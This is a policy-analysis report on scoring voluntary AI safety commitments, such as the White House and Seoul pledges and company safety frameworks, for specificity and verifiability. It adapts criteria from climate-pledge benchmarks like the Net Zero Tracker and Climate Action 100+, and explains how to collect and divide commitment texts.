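# Measuring the Specificity and Verifiability of Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

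## What AI companies have promised and what a score can measure

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, protect, release and report on their systems. No law required the companies to make them, and in general nobody can penalise a company for breaking one. Most fall into three groups: eight commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023, a list that companies agreed with the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the safety frameworks, which are policies that each company writes and publishes for itself. Researchers have begun to grade these promises. What a grade can measure depends on what the companies promised, which differs a good deal among the three groups.

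### The White House commitments

The first seven signatories, on 21 July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their commitments appear in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to:

1. test models through red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do;
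2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar marks so that users can tell when audio or images come from AI;
6. publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, and on its proper uses;
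7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are far more specific than others. Commitment 6 lists what a report should contain, including the safety tests that the company ran. Under commitment 7 the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which seems hard for any company to break. Even the more specific commitments have gaps. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the companies promised to red-team their models without saying how the results would affect the decision to release. A company could get alarming results, release the model anyway and still have kept its commitment.

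Eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They point out that the commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but the list includes no way to decide when that has happened.

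The September signatories agreed to a slightly different text from the July signatories. The July commitments about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore release many models that the commitments did not cover. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it applies to every company's next flagship. But it is looser in another respect, because signatories need to address the listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A grader who holds all sixteen companies to the same text will therefore score some of them incorrectly.

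### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other six were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. In February 2025 the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, bringing the total to twenty. Ten of the twenty had also signed the White House list.

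*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, restates the White House list in one long sentence. The new commitment was to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each signatory also promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep risk below them, and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

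That last promise is arguably the most far-reaching in any of the three sets of commitments, but each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories agreed that trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", should have a say, and that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". "Should" is weak wording for such an important condition. A company that sets its thresholds so high or so vaguely that no model could ever be shown to cross them has not clearly broken any commitment. The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry all this out, except where a company judges that disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society.

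### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes it as the developer's statement of how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and Anthropic published the first example in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, all of them Seoul signatories, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

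Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will have a certain safeguard in place before it goes further. The condition is a capability threshold. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpts, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

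*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a complete promise of this kind would need: a measurable sign that the risk has arrived, a measurable sign that the safeguard works, reasoning to show that a safeguard at that level is enough to contain the risk, and a commitment to pause if the company cannot get the safeguard to that standard. Few frameworks come close. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies leave themselves room on the big decisions, including whether to halt development, with wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, although all twelve companies had by then joined the Seoul commitments (ten at the summit, Nvidia and Magic later) and so had promised not to develop a model whose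 risks they could not contain. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a report card on AI companies, the graders credited five leading developers with fuller frameworks but complained that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

OpenAI has since had to apply the conditional promise at its highest level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had said that it was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety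 rules after the Hugging Face breach*). What the company owed the public at that moment therefore depends on which version was in force. Companies routinely revise these policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4.

Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, since California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most of the industry's risk management remained voluntary. Companies also still choose most of the wording of their frameworks.

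### Specificity, verifiability, ambition and delivery

A grader scores one commitment at a time. A commitment is a statement in which a company binds itself, at any strength, to a practice or a result. Zhu counts statements worded anywhere from "must" to "may". A reader who asks whether a commitment is good may mean one of four things.

Specificity is how precisely the wording states who will do what, for which systems, at what threshold and by when. Verifiability is how well someone outside the company can establish whether it kept the commitment. Ambition is how much the commitment, if kept, would reduce risk beyond what the company would have done anyway. Delivery is whether the company did what it said. A commitment can easily be strong on one of these and weak on another.

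| Invented promise | Specificity | Verifiability | Ambition | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will delete every copy of a retired model's weights within 30 days of retiring it." | High | None | Modest | Perhaps; no outsider can tell |
| "We will publish information about the safety of our models." | Low | High | Low | Any web page will do |
| "We will make advanced AI safe for everyone." | None | None | Enormous | Nothing could settle it |
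| "On each launch day in 2027 we will post the new model's name on our website." | High | High | None | Almost certain |

The promise to delete weights is already about as exact as it could be, and more exact wording would not help outsiders verify it, because they cannot see into the company's storage. Wang and colleagues address vagueness and unverifiability separately in their advice to governments. They ask that commitments be precise about the goal and about what evidence would show completion. They also ask that commitments enable public verification, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing.

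People also mistake poor verifiability for a failure to deliver. On the White House commitment to protect model weights, Wang and colleagues gave the sixteen companies an average of 17 percent, and eleven scored zero. A zero means only that they found no public document sufficient to show that a company had done what it promised, so a company that kept its security measures private could score the same as one that had none. Apart from commitment 6, on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and a firm with excellent security may have good reasons not to.

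Even when a promise is precise and dated, outsiders can be left relying on the company's own report that it was kept. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method was to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public bounty programme combined, when tested on the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, well before the deadline. The goal has a date, a subject and a standard for success, which is more than most commitments have. But Anthropic chose the standard, ran the comparison and announced the result, so how far outsiders can confirm it depends on how much of the comparison Anthropic publishes.

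Delivery is also harder to judge in frameworks because so many of their promises are conditional. Until a model crosses the threshold that triggers a promise, the company has nothing to deliver, so the absence of violations may mean only that the condition has not been met. The text also does not show what happens inside the company. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limits of their own grading, since a company may do less or more than it documents.

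Ambition is probably the property most readers care about, and the one graders are least likely to agree on. To judge it, a grader needs a view of how dangerous the models are, how well the safeguards work and what the company would have done without the promise, and experts disagree about all three. People with opposite views of AI risk can still agree on whether a sentence contains a date. This is the best reason to score specificity and verifiability separately from ambition.

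Grading commitments on their wording favours the launch-day promise in the table, and a company could improve its grade by promising less in more exact terms. This drawback seems tolerable as long as nobody treats a high grade as a sign of safety. A high grade means that the company has said something definite that others can check, and whether the commitment is worth having is a separate judgement.

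### Why climate pledges are the model

People who grade corporate climate pledges met these problems earlier and on a larger scale. Thousands of companies have set voluntary targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions, many under the label "net zero", and no authority enforces all of them. Two companies could make the same headline claim with very different plans behind it, so research groups had to draw up their own criteria, such as whether a target covered emissions from suppliers and whether it came with an interim target due before the final goal. Some of the climate targets have already come due, so researchers can compare what companies wrote with what they did.

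That experience raises two questions about AI commitments. The first is how to score a commitment's specificity and verifiability so that another reader, working independently, would give it much the same marks. The second is whether vague wording predicts that a company will not do what it promised. If it does, a reader could treat low marks on the day of publication as an early warning; otherwise, the marks are little more than a judgement on drafting.

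## Criteria from climate pledges and how they transfer to AI

A company that pledges net zero promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions and to balance whatever remains by removing an equal amount from the atmosphere. Companies have wide latitude in how they meet the second half of that promise, because many plan to buy carbon credits, which fund cuts or removals elsewhere, and count those as their own. Graders therefore assess what they call pledge integrity, or whether a pledge has the parts that make its headline claim meaningful.

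The UN Secretary-General's expert group on net-zero commitments drew up an influential list of those parts in *Integrity Matters*, its report of November 2022. The group told companies to set interim targets as well as a final one, to cover their whole value chain, to publish a plan and to report on it every year, with independent checks. Companies were also not to count carbon credits towards their interim cuts, lobby against climate policy or invest in new fossil fuel supply. Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, drew on these recommendations, on guidance from the International Organization for Standardization and on a UN-backed campaign called Race to Zero. They settled on eight criteria:

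1. The company has formally adopted the target.
2. The target year is 2050 or earlier.
3. The company has set an interim target.
4. A published plan explains how the company will meet both the interim and the final target.
5. The company reports on its progress every year.
6. The company explains how it will use carbon credits, and on what conditions.
7. The target covers all greenhouse gases.
8. The target covers all three "scopes": the company's own emissions (scope 1), those from the energy it buys (scope 2) and those of its suppliers and customers (scope 3).

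A reader can answer nearly all of these questions from the company's documents, without any view on how fast the climate is warming. Most standards for net-zero pledges cover similar topics. Oxford Net Zero (2024) sorted their criteria into seven stages, starting with governance and emissions measurement and ending with public reporting. The standards sometimes disagree, and Becker et al. (2026) describe major gaps and inconsistencies in the guidance for organisations.

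### The Net Zero Tracker

The Net Zero Tracker, a joint project of four research groups, applied criteria like these to 4,083 entities in its 2025 Stocktake, covering almost every country, many large cities and regions, and about 2,000 of the largest listed companies. Under Net Zero Tracker's *Methodology*, a trained volunteer searches a company's website, reports and press coverage for any of eleven phrases, such as "carbon neutral" or "science-based target". If one turns up, the volunteer answers a codebook of questions about the target, using only public information and recording whatever is in force that day. A second volunteer then checks the same company. In an earlier version of the project, the two got identical results in 94 percent of cases.

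Some of the answers receive a green, orange or red rating. A plan gets green if it specifies how far the company will apply each measure, covers every scope in the target, schedules regular reviews and estimates the resulting cuts. A plan that meets only some of these conditions gets orange. On carbon credits, companies that rule them out get green, and those that set at least one condition on their use get orange. Companies that would use credits without conditions get red, as do companies that don't mention them, so that a company can't improve its rating by removing its statement on credits.

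In 2025, 1,245 listed companies had a net-zero target or a similar one. Straub and colleagues found that 69 percent of them had a plan, but only 90 companies, or 7 percent, met all the criteria. A year later, Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* put those shares at 78 and 11 percent. It also found that, among the world's 50 largest listed companies, more were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them.

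Even the 11 percent figure may be too high. The 2025 report lists eight criteria in its text but shows seven in its charts of results, and the 2026 edition also counts seven. The charts omit coverage of all three scopes, so a company could apparently pass without promising anything about its suppliers or customers. The project also does not check whether companies carry out their plans, and it warns in its methodology that a target with many green lights is not necessarily a good one.

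### The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor

The NewClimate Institute, one of the four groups behind the Tracker, also publishes the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which covers far fewer companies in much more depth. Its analysts rate transparency, meaning how much a company discloses, and integrity, meaning whether what it discloses lives up to the claim. Version 5.0 of the method, which NewClimate Institute (2025) summarises, has four areas:

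- tracking and disclosing emissions;
- setting specific and well-supported targets;
- carrying out the main changes that the company's sector needs;
- taking responsibility for the emissions that continue.

The 2025 revision gave more weight to the second and third areas and added a check on how a company's emissions have changed over the past five years.

The Monitor's analysts also calculate what share of its total footprint a company has promised to cut. They multiply each part's share of the footprint by the cut promised for that part, then add the results. Across the 25 large companies in the first edition, in 2022, scope 3 made up 87 percent of emissions on average. If a company with that profile promises to eliminate its scope 1 and 2 emissions but says nothing about scope 3, it has promised a cut of 13 percent (0.13 × 100 + 0.87 × 0), even if it calls the pledge "carbon neutral".

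When the NewClimate Institute did this for the 25 companies, the headline pledges of 13 came to an average emissions cut of 40 percent. The analysts could find no specific commitment from the other 12. Together, the 25 had promised to cut less than 20 percent of their combined 2.7 billion tonnes of emissions.

Only one of the 25, the Danish shipping company Maersk, reached the category of "reasonable integrity". The analysts gave three main reasons:

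- **Depth of the cut.** Maersk had promised to reduce emissions across its whole value chain by at least 90 percent by 2040, in an industry where the necessary technology was still immature.
- **Money behind the plan.** It was investing heavily in alternative fuels, and conventional marine fuel accounted for about 60 percent of its footprint.
- **No dubious claims.** It had not declared itself carbon neutral on the strength of offsets, and it paid for carbon removal without using it to cancel out its own emissions.

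Maersk did badly on renewable electricity, about which the analysts found very little information. It still made the category because its overall rating in that edition was the average of its four area ratings, so strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. Under the Tracker's test, a single missing part is enough to fail. Grading Maersk also required the analysts to decide what counts as ambitious for a shipping company, and someone with a different view of marine fuels might well have graded it differently.

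### Climate Action 100+

Climate Action 100+ is a group of more than 600 investors who press the world's largest corporate emitters to act on climate change. Its benchmark covers 164 companies. The TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, did most of the grading in 2025, using Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark Disclosure Framework Assessment Methodology V2.2* (2025).

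The method has eleven topics, from long-term targets to governance. Each topic breaks down into narrower parts, which break down into yes-or-no questions called "metrics". The benchmark uses "indicator" for the broad topic, while most other work on pledges uses it for the single question. A company gets a Yes on a topic if it meets all the criteria, a Partial if it meets some, and a No if it meets none.

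The rules for recording a target are appealing largely because they are strict and fairly mechanical. A statement counts as a target only if it gives at least a year and a percentage. A promise to hold emissions at their current level counts as a target of 0 percent. If a company has several targets, analysts use the one that covers the largest share of its emissions, or the most recent if there is a tie. They also save the source document and the exact text so that others can check the entry.

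Some metrics depend on others. Suppose a steelmaker promises to halve the emissions from its own plants by 2035 and publishes a detailed plan for new furnaces. It scores Yes for having a medium-term target because it has given a percentage and a year. The next metric requires the target to cover at least 95 percent of scope 1 and 2 emissions combined. The steelmaker's target leaves out emissions from the electricity it buys, so it scores No unless it can show that its own plants account for nearly all of the total. It also has no target for the years after 2035.

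Under the notes to the 2026 round in Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark Framework Assessments*, a company can score for its strategy only if its long-term target and a nearer one both pass the 95 percent test. The plan for new furnaces therefore earns nothing. The rule stops a company from collecting marks for detail on a pledge that covers very little, though it seems harsh.

Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark 2025 Results* (2025) found that 85 percent of companies had a target for 2029 to 2035 and 80 percent had one for 2036 to 2050, but only 41 percent had one that fell due by 2028. While 55 percent described the specific actions they would take, only 8 percent met the full standard for a decarbonisation strategy, up from 4 percent the year before. The full standard also requires companies to state how much each action will contribute and what role offsets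 will play. Because companies publish their emissions, the analysts could also check whether those emissions had fallen. Over the past three years, 69 percent of companies had reduced their scope 1 and 2 emissions, but only 32 percent had cut emissions per unit of output as fast as a 1.5°C pathway for their sector requires.

Grading at this level of detail needs regular maintenance. Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark* lets companies review their draft assessments and correct factual errors. In April 2026, Climate Action 100+ (2026) brought in a new partner to grade governance and absolute emissions, and removed or reworded a small number of metrics, so some metrics can no longer be compared year on year. Groups that grade AI commitments can expect the same problem whenever they improve their questions.

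### The AI counterparts

The AI column in this table is a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

| Climate criterion | What climate graders check | AI counterpart | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions scope | The share of emissions that the target covers | Which models and risk areas the promise covers, and whether it includes models used only inside the company | Needs rebuilding |
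| Baseline | The base year | The reference capability: what the company compares a model with when it judges added risk | Needs rebuilding |
| End point | Net zero by 2050 | The level of risk that the company calls intolerable | Needs rebuilding |
| Interim targets | Dated cuts before the final year | Dated evaluations and reports | Yes |
| Implementation plan | Measures, their extent and their expected effect | Safeguards named in advance, with a test of whether they work | Yes |
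| Progress reports | Annual reports | Reports at fixed intervals and with each major model | Yes |
| Accountability | Board oversight, executive pay, auditors | A named officer who can stop a release, a board duty, an outside auditor | Mostly |
| Offsets and other escape routes | Whether the company rules out credits or limits them | Clauses that loosen safeguards depending on what competitors do | Yes, with a different rationale |
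| No counterpart | | The trigger: who tests for it, how often, and what result counts | New |

### Criteria that survive

The criteria that transfer most easily are those a grader can check by reading, and interim targets are the clearest example. Promises for 2050 are easy for a chief executive to make, and the gap between the 80 percent of companies with long-term targets and the 41 percent with short-term ones suggests that many take advantage of this. AI companies seldom give dates at all, though the Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks and Anthropic's jailbreak goal were exceptions. For AI, an interim target would be a date by which the company will run a named test or publish a named report, whether or not any model has crossed a threshold by then.

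The criteria for implementation plans transfer to AI with little change. To score Yes in the 2026 climate round, a company's actions must relate to its stated targets, address its main sources of emissions and be concrete and specific to the company. A grader can similarly check whether an AI company ties its safeguards to a particular threshold, whether they address the main ways the model could cause harm, and whether the company describes them concretely enough for someone to tell if they are in place. The contingency rule also transfers, so a company that lists impressive safeguards without saying what would trigger them should get no more credit than the steelmaker got for its furnaces.

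If AI follows the climate pattern, most frameworks will list some safeguards, but very few will specify how much risk each one removes. Stelling and colleagues' requirements for a complete promise, which include a measurable sign that a safeguard works, are if anything more demanding than the climate criteria.

The accountability criterion transfers to AI in part. Under the 2026 climate notes, a company must give responsibility for sustainability to its highest governing body and name the functions or committees that carry out the work. General references to board expertise earn no credit. The same questions suit AI companies, but the useful one is probably who can stop a release.

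Criteria that rely on auditors are harder to apply to AI. Outside auditors check company accounts, so the Carbon Tracker Initiative, another of the benchmark's research partners, can read the accounts and the auditors' reports to see whether they adequately account for climate risk. In Europe and the UK, 81 percent of the companies it assessed met some of its criteria. AI companies have no comparable audited statement about the safety of their models, so a grader would have to check whether the company has hired an outside auditor and what that auditor was allowed to see.

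Carbon credits are the best-known loophole in climate pledges. Almost a third of the companies in the Tracker's database allow themselves to use credits to meet their net-zero targets, and 60 percent of those set no conditions, according to Straub and colleagues. The closest equivalent in AI is a clause about competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Under the Tracker's rules, that clause would be rated orange. A framework that didn't mention competitors would be rated red, as a climate pledge that doesn't mention credits is.

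Carbon offsets are only partly comparable to clauses that let an AI company relax its commitments after a competitor releases a dangerous system. A company that buys a carbon credit claims that emissions fell elsewhere to make up for its own. The argument for the AI clause is instead that once a dangerous system is available, holding back a similar one prevents little extra harm. That may be true in some cases, but such a clause lets the least careful company loosen the promises of all the others. A grader should at least record whether a commitment contains one, what would activate it, and whether the company promises to tell the public when it uses it.

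### Criteria that need rebuilding

AI has no equivalent of the tonne of carbon dioxide. The Monitor's calculation works because tonnes emitted by a furnace and a lorry can be added together. Nobody can add the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen to the risk that it helps someone break into a power grid, or say that a promise covers 95 percent of the total. The closest thing to a shared unit is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26. But two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do and how well their developers have protected them.

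Measurements of emissions in tonnes are also imprecise. According to IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), flexibility in accounting alone can make a company's reported emissions vary by about a factor of two, which is enough to move a company from the leaders to the laggards. Climate graders can still tell that a pledge covers 13 percent of a footprint and not 95, but AI graders have no way to make even that distinction. For now, they can only list what a commitment covers, such as whether it applies to models that only the company's own staff use, whether it covers cyberattacks as well as biological weapons, and whether it still applies after someone modifies the model. Each of these is a yes-or-no question, and graders should not convert the number of yeses into a percentage of risk.

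Scope is harder to check for AI commitments because there is no inventory of models. Companies that report their emissions publish a total, so a reader can see what a target leaves out, and researchers could later check what became of targets due in 2020. AI companies publish no complete list of their models, and outsiders may not know about a model in internal use. A commitment to test "all frontier models" might therefore cover three models or thirty. The AI version of the scope criterion should also include whether the company says which models it has counted.

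Climate graders record a pledge's base year because a 50 percent cut can't be interpreted without knowing the starting point. The equivalent for AI is the baseline against which a model's dangerous abilities are compared. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave an unusually clear baseline for biology, measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, much like a base year. If a company instead compares its new model with what competitors already offer, the baseline rises as the industry advances, and a model that would have caused widespread alarm two years earlier adds little risk by comparison. The September 2023 White House commitments also used a moving baseline, each signatory's own best model. A grader should record both what the baseline is and whether it is fixed.

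Climate pledges also share an end point set by physics. Warming stops when net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, and limiting it to about 1.5°C means reaching net zero in the early 2050s. This lets Climate Action 100+ compare each company's emissions with a pathway for its sector. No comparable finding establishes how much AI risk is tolerable, and the Seoul commitments leave each signatory to decide. A grader can check whether a company states a threshold and explains how it chose it, but judging whether the threshold is in the right place means assessing the company's ambition.

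The largest difference is probably that so many AI commitments are conditional. Climate targets usually fall due on a set date, whatever else happens. One exception is the 2050 net-zero target that Jair Bolsonaro announced for Brazil in 2021, which depended on the country receiving money from abroad. In AI frameworks, the company usually decides whether the conditions have been met, as OpenAI did with Astra.

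Climate criteria don't cover promises to apply a safeguard when a test result crosses a threshold, so a grader also needs to ask who runs the test, how often, what result triggers the safeguard, and whether the company must tell anyone. A promise with a vague trigger should score badly even if the safeguard is strict.

Of two commitments from the previous section, the narrower one scores much higher on the adapted climate criteria, although the broader one would matter far more if kept. Anthropic's jailbreak goal has a date and a clear baseline in the bounty participants' combined results, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons. The Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks cannot be contained covers far more, but it gives no baseline or test date and lets the company decide what triggers it.

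Graders of AI companies have mostly taken their criteria from sources other than climate benchmarks. Wang and colleagues based their rubric on the text of the White House commitments, and Stelling and colleagues adapted risk management principles from safety-critical industries. Their criteria overlap considerably with the climate criteria, but neither study transferred a climate benchmark criterion by criterion, so neither shows how well a full set of climate criteria would work on AI.

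The three climate graders mostly score a company as a whole, around one headline target. Some researchers do score climate texts statement by statement, as with the Cheap Talk Index, the share of a company's commitment statements that are not specific. An AI safety framework has no single headline target and may contain dozens of promises, with a threshold on one page, the matching safeguard several pages later and the exception in a footnote. Someone therefore has to decide where one commitment ends and the next begins before a grader can apply any of these criteria.

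## Collecting the texts and dividing them into single commitments

Before scoring anything, a grader has to choose which documents to read, which copy of each to use, which sentences count as commitments, and where one commitment ends and the next begins. Any of these choices can change a company's result. The five commitments below are good test cases because they come from very different kinds of text.

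| Commitment | Who and when | Key wording | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework promise | Sixteen companies, 21 May 2024 | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks", by the summit in France | Text agreed with governments in Seoul |
| Trust and safety clause | Seven companies, 21 July 2023 | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | Text agreed with the White House |
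| Compute promise | OpenAI, 5 July 2023 | "20% of the compute we've secured to date", for superalignment | Company blog post |
| 2x threshold | Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025 | "AI progress substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Safety framework |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, 30 November 2026 | "we will not apply that model to research aimed at improving" the abilities of later ones, for 14 days after training it | Chief executive's essay |

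Superalignment was OpenAI's name for research on how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Compute is the processing power that such research uses. The 2x threshold applies to a model that can speed up AI research or has already done so.

A grader should take the wording from the original text, because summaries change it. In the Seoul text archived by AGORA, the companies commit to developing their most advanced models responsibly and to demonstrating this by publishing a framework. The next day, the UK government described these as frameworks on how companies "will measure the risks" of their models, leaving out the thresholds and safeguards that the signed text also calls for. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the 14-day wait applies to every new advanced model that Anthropic might use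 in developing later ones. Anthropic's original text covers only models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic adopted the wait "as an experiment", which the article omits.

### Which documents to read

Safety frameworks are a good place to start because they are standing policies, most have version numbers and dates, and they contain many commitments. Zhu traced 33 from the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework and 73 from the first version of Anthropic's.

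A document's content is a better guide than its title to whether it fits the definition of a safety framework. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted Nvidia's "Frontier AI Risk Assessment" as a framework, but not Samsung's "on-device AI Safety Framework" or IBM's summary of its existing governance practices.

A grader who read only frameworks would miss four of the five commitments in the table. Texts that companies agreed with governments belong in the collection, and so do companies' own announcements. OpenAI published the compute promise under its own name on its own website, so it counts as a commitment even though it appeared in a blog post.

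Statements by executives are harder to classify because it is often unclear whether they are speaking for the company. The 14-day wait appeared on the personal website of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but the passage, reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), begins with what "Anthropic will adopt". A workable rule is to count an executive's statement if it is written or recorded and the promise is the company's, not the speaker's.

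Reading more widely makes companies harder to compare. A company that publishes daily will produce more loose promises than one that rarely publishes, and a grader who searches harder at one company will find more promises there. It helps to search the same kinds of source for every company up to the same date, as Wang and colleagues did with a cut-off of 31 December 2024, and to report results for frameworks separately from results for everything else.

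Model cards, which companies publish alongside a model to report its abilities and test results, mostly serve as evidence of whether companies kept their commitments, rather than as sources of commitments. Zhu left them out because they record what a company did at one point in time. Wang and colleagues used them, together with blog posts and press releases, to look for evidence that companies had kept their promises. If a model card includes a statement about what the company will do in future, that statement goes on the list of commitments.

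### Keeping dated copies

Companies sometimes replace a text but keep its address or version number. Zhu found nine files replaced this way. Most of the differences were trivial, such as the corrected spelling of a contributor's surname. Two were material, both in Meta's framework. By 28 March 2025, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its statement of which models the framework covered, so the framework no longer applied to models that only equalled the best available. Meta still called the document version 1.1, so two people who cite that version may be referring to different commitments.

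The Seoul text also changed. The official page that AGORA copied gained signatories on 7 February 2025, at the same address, while the archived copy from September 2024 lists the original sixteen. A grader needs both versions to determine which companies had made the promise by a given date.

For each document, a grader should keep the file exactly as published, a plain-text version, the URL, the retrieval date and the version label. Zhu also stored a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, so a grader who revisits the page can tell whether the document has changed without rereading it. For web pages, it is better to hash the extracted text, since menus and banners often change.

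Collecting the texts early helps because older versions can become unavailable. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which accompanies its Responsible Scaling Policy, lists four versions since December 2025, but the first three were no longer available when Zhu tried to collect them, so readers can't check the changes Anthropic reports. For fourteen other files, Zhu had to rely on the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages.

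### Which sentences count

Zhu includes a sentence if the company is its grammatical subject and it either contains a verb of commitment or describes a standing practice. The company can appear as "we", by name or through a named internal role. The verbs of commitment are "will", "must", "commit", "shall", "intend", "aim", "expect", "may", "could", "consider" and "plan". Zhu ranks a standing practice, such as "We test every model before release", as highly as "we will", reasoning that policies normally express lasting commitments in the present tense.

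The rule excludes descriptions of risk, definitions, reports of past tests and statements about what other people must do. Amodei's essay, for example, proposes that the law impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. That is a recommendation to legislators, so a grader should attribute only the 14-day waiting period to Anthropic.

Counting sentences with "may" and "could" keeps the vaguest companies from looking more committed than they are. A sentence such as "We may consult outside experts" promises almost nothing, but if a framework has ten sentences with "will" and thirty with "may", dropping the thirty would make it look as though the company had made only firm promises.

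Zhu wrote the rule for frameworks, and it needs some adjustment for other texts. In a blog post, the present tense often describes only what a company is doing at the time, so it should count only where the practice is clearly meant to last. The list of verbs should also include "undertake", which the Seoul signatories used, and "dedicating", which OpenAI used when it announced the compute, because both are plainly promises. "Hope" is probably too weak to include, because a company that fails to do what it hoped has not broken its word. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), for example, describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time.

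The 2x threshold fails both parts of the inclusion rule, because it is a definition and Google DeepMind is not its subject. Zhu traced it as a commitment anyway. That seems right, because the threshold determines when the company's related promises take effect, and raising it would weaken them even if their wording stayed the same. A definition should therefore count as part of any commitment that depends on it.

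### Conditions, lists and scattered promises

A conditional promise, such as "if a model crosses the threshold, we will delay its release", counts as one commitment because neither half is a promise without the other. Alternatives should stay together too. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. A grader who split this in two would record a promise to pause and a promise to delay, but Anthropic had made neither, since it could keep its word by doing just one.

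Sometimes the condition is the company's own opinion. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, an early stage of training, for its next model until January and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by then. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei states a belief that AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Both statements pass the inclusion rule, but they should score low on verifiability because outsiders would struggle to tell whether either condition had been met.

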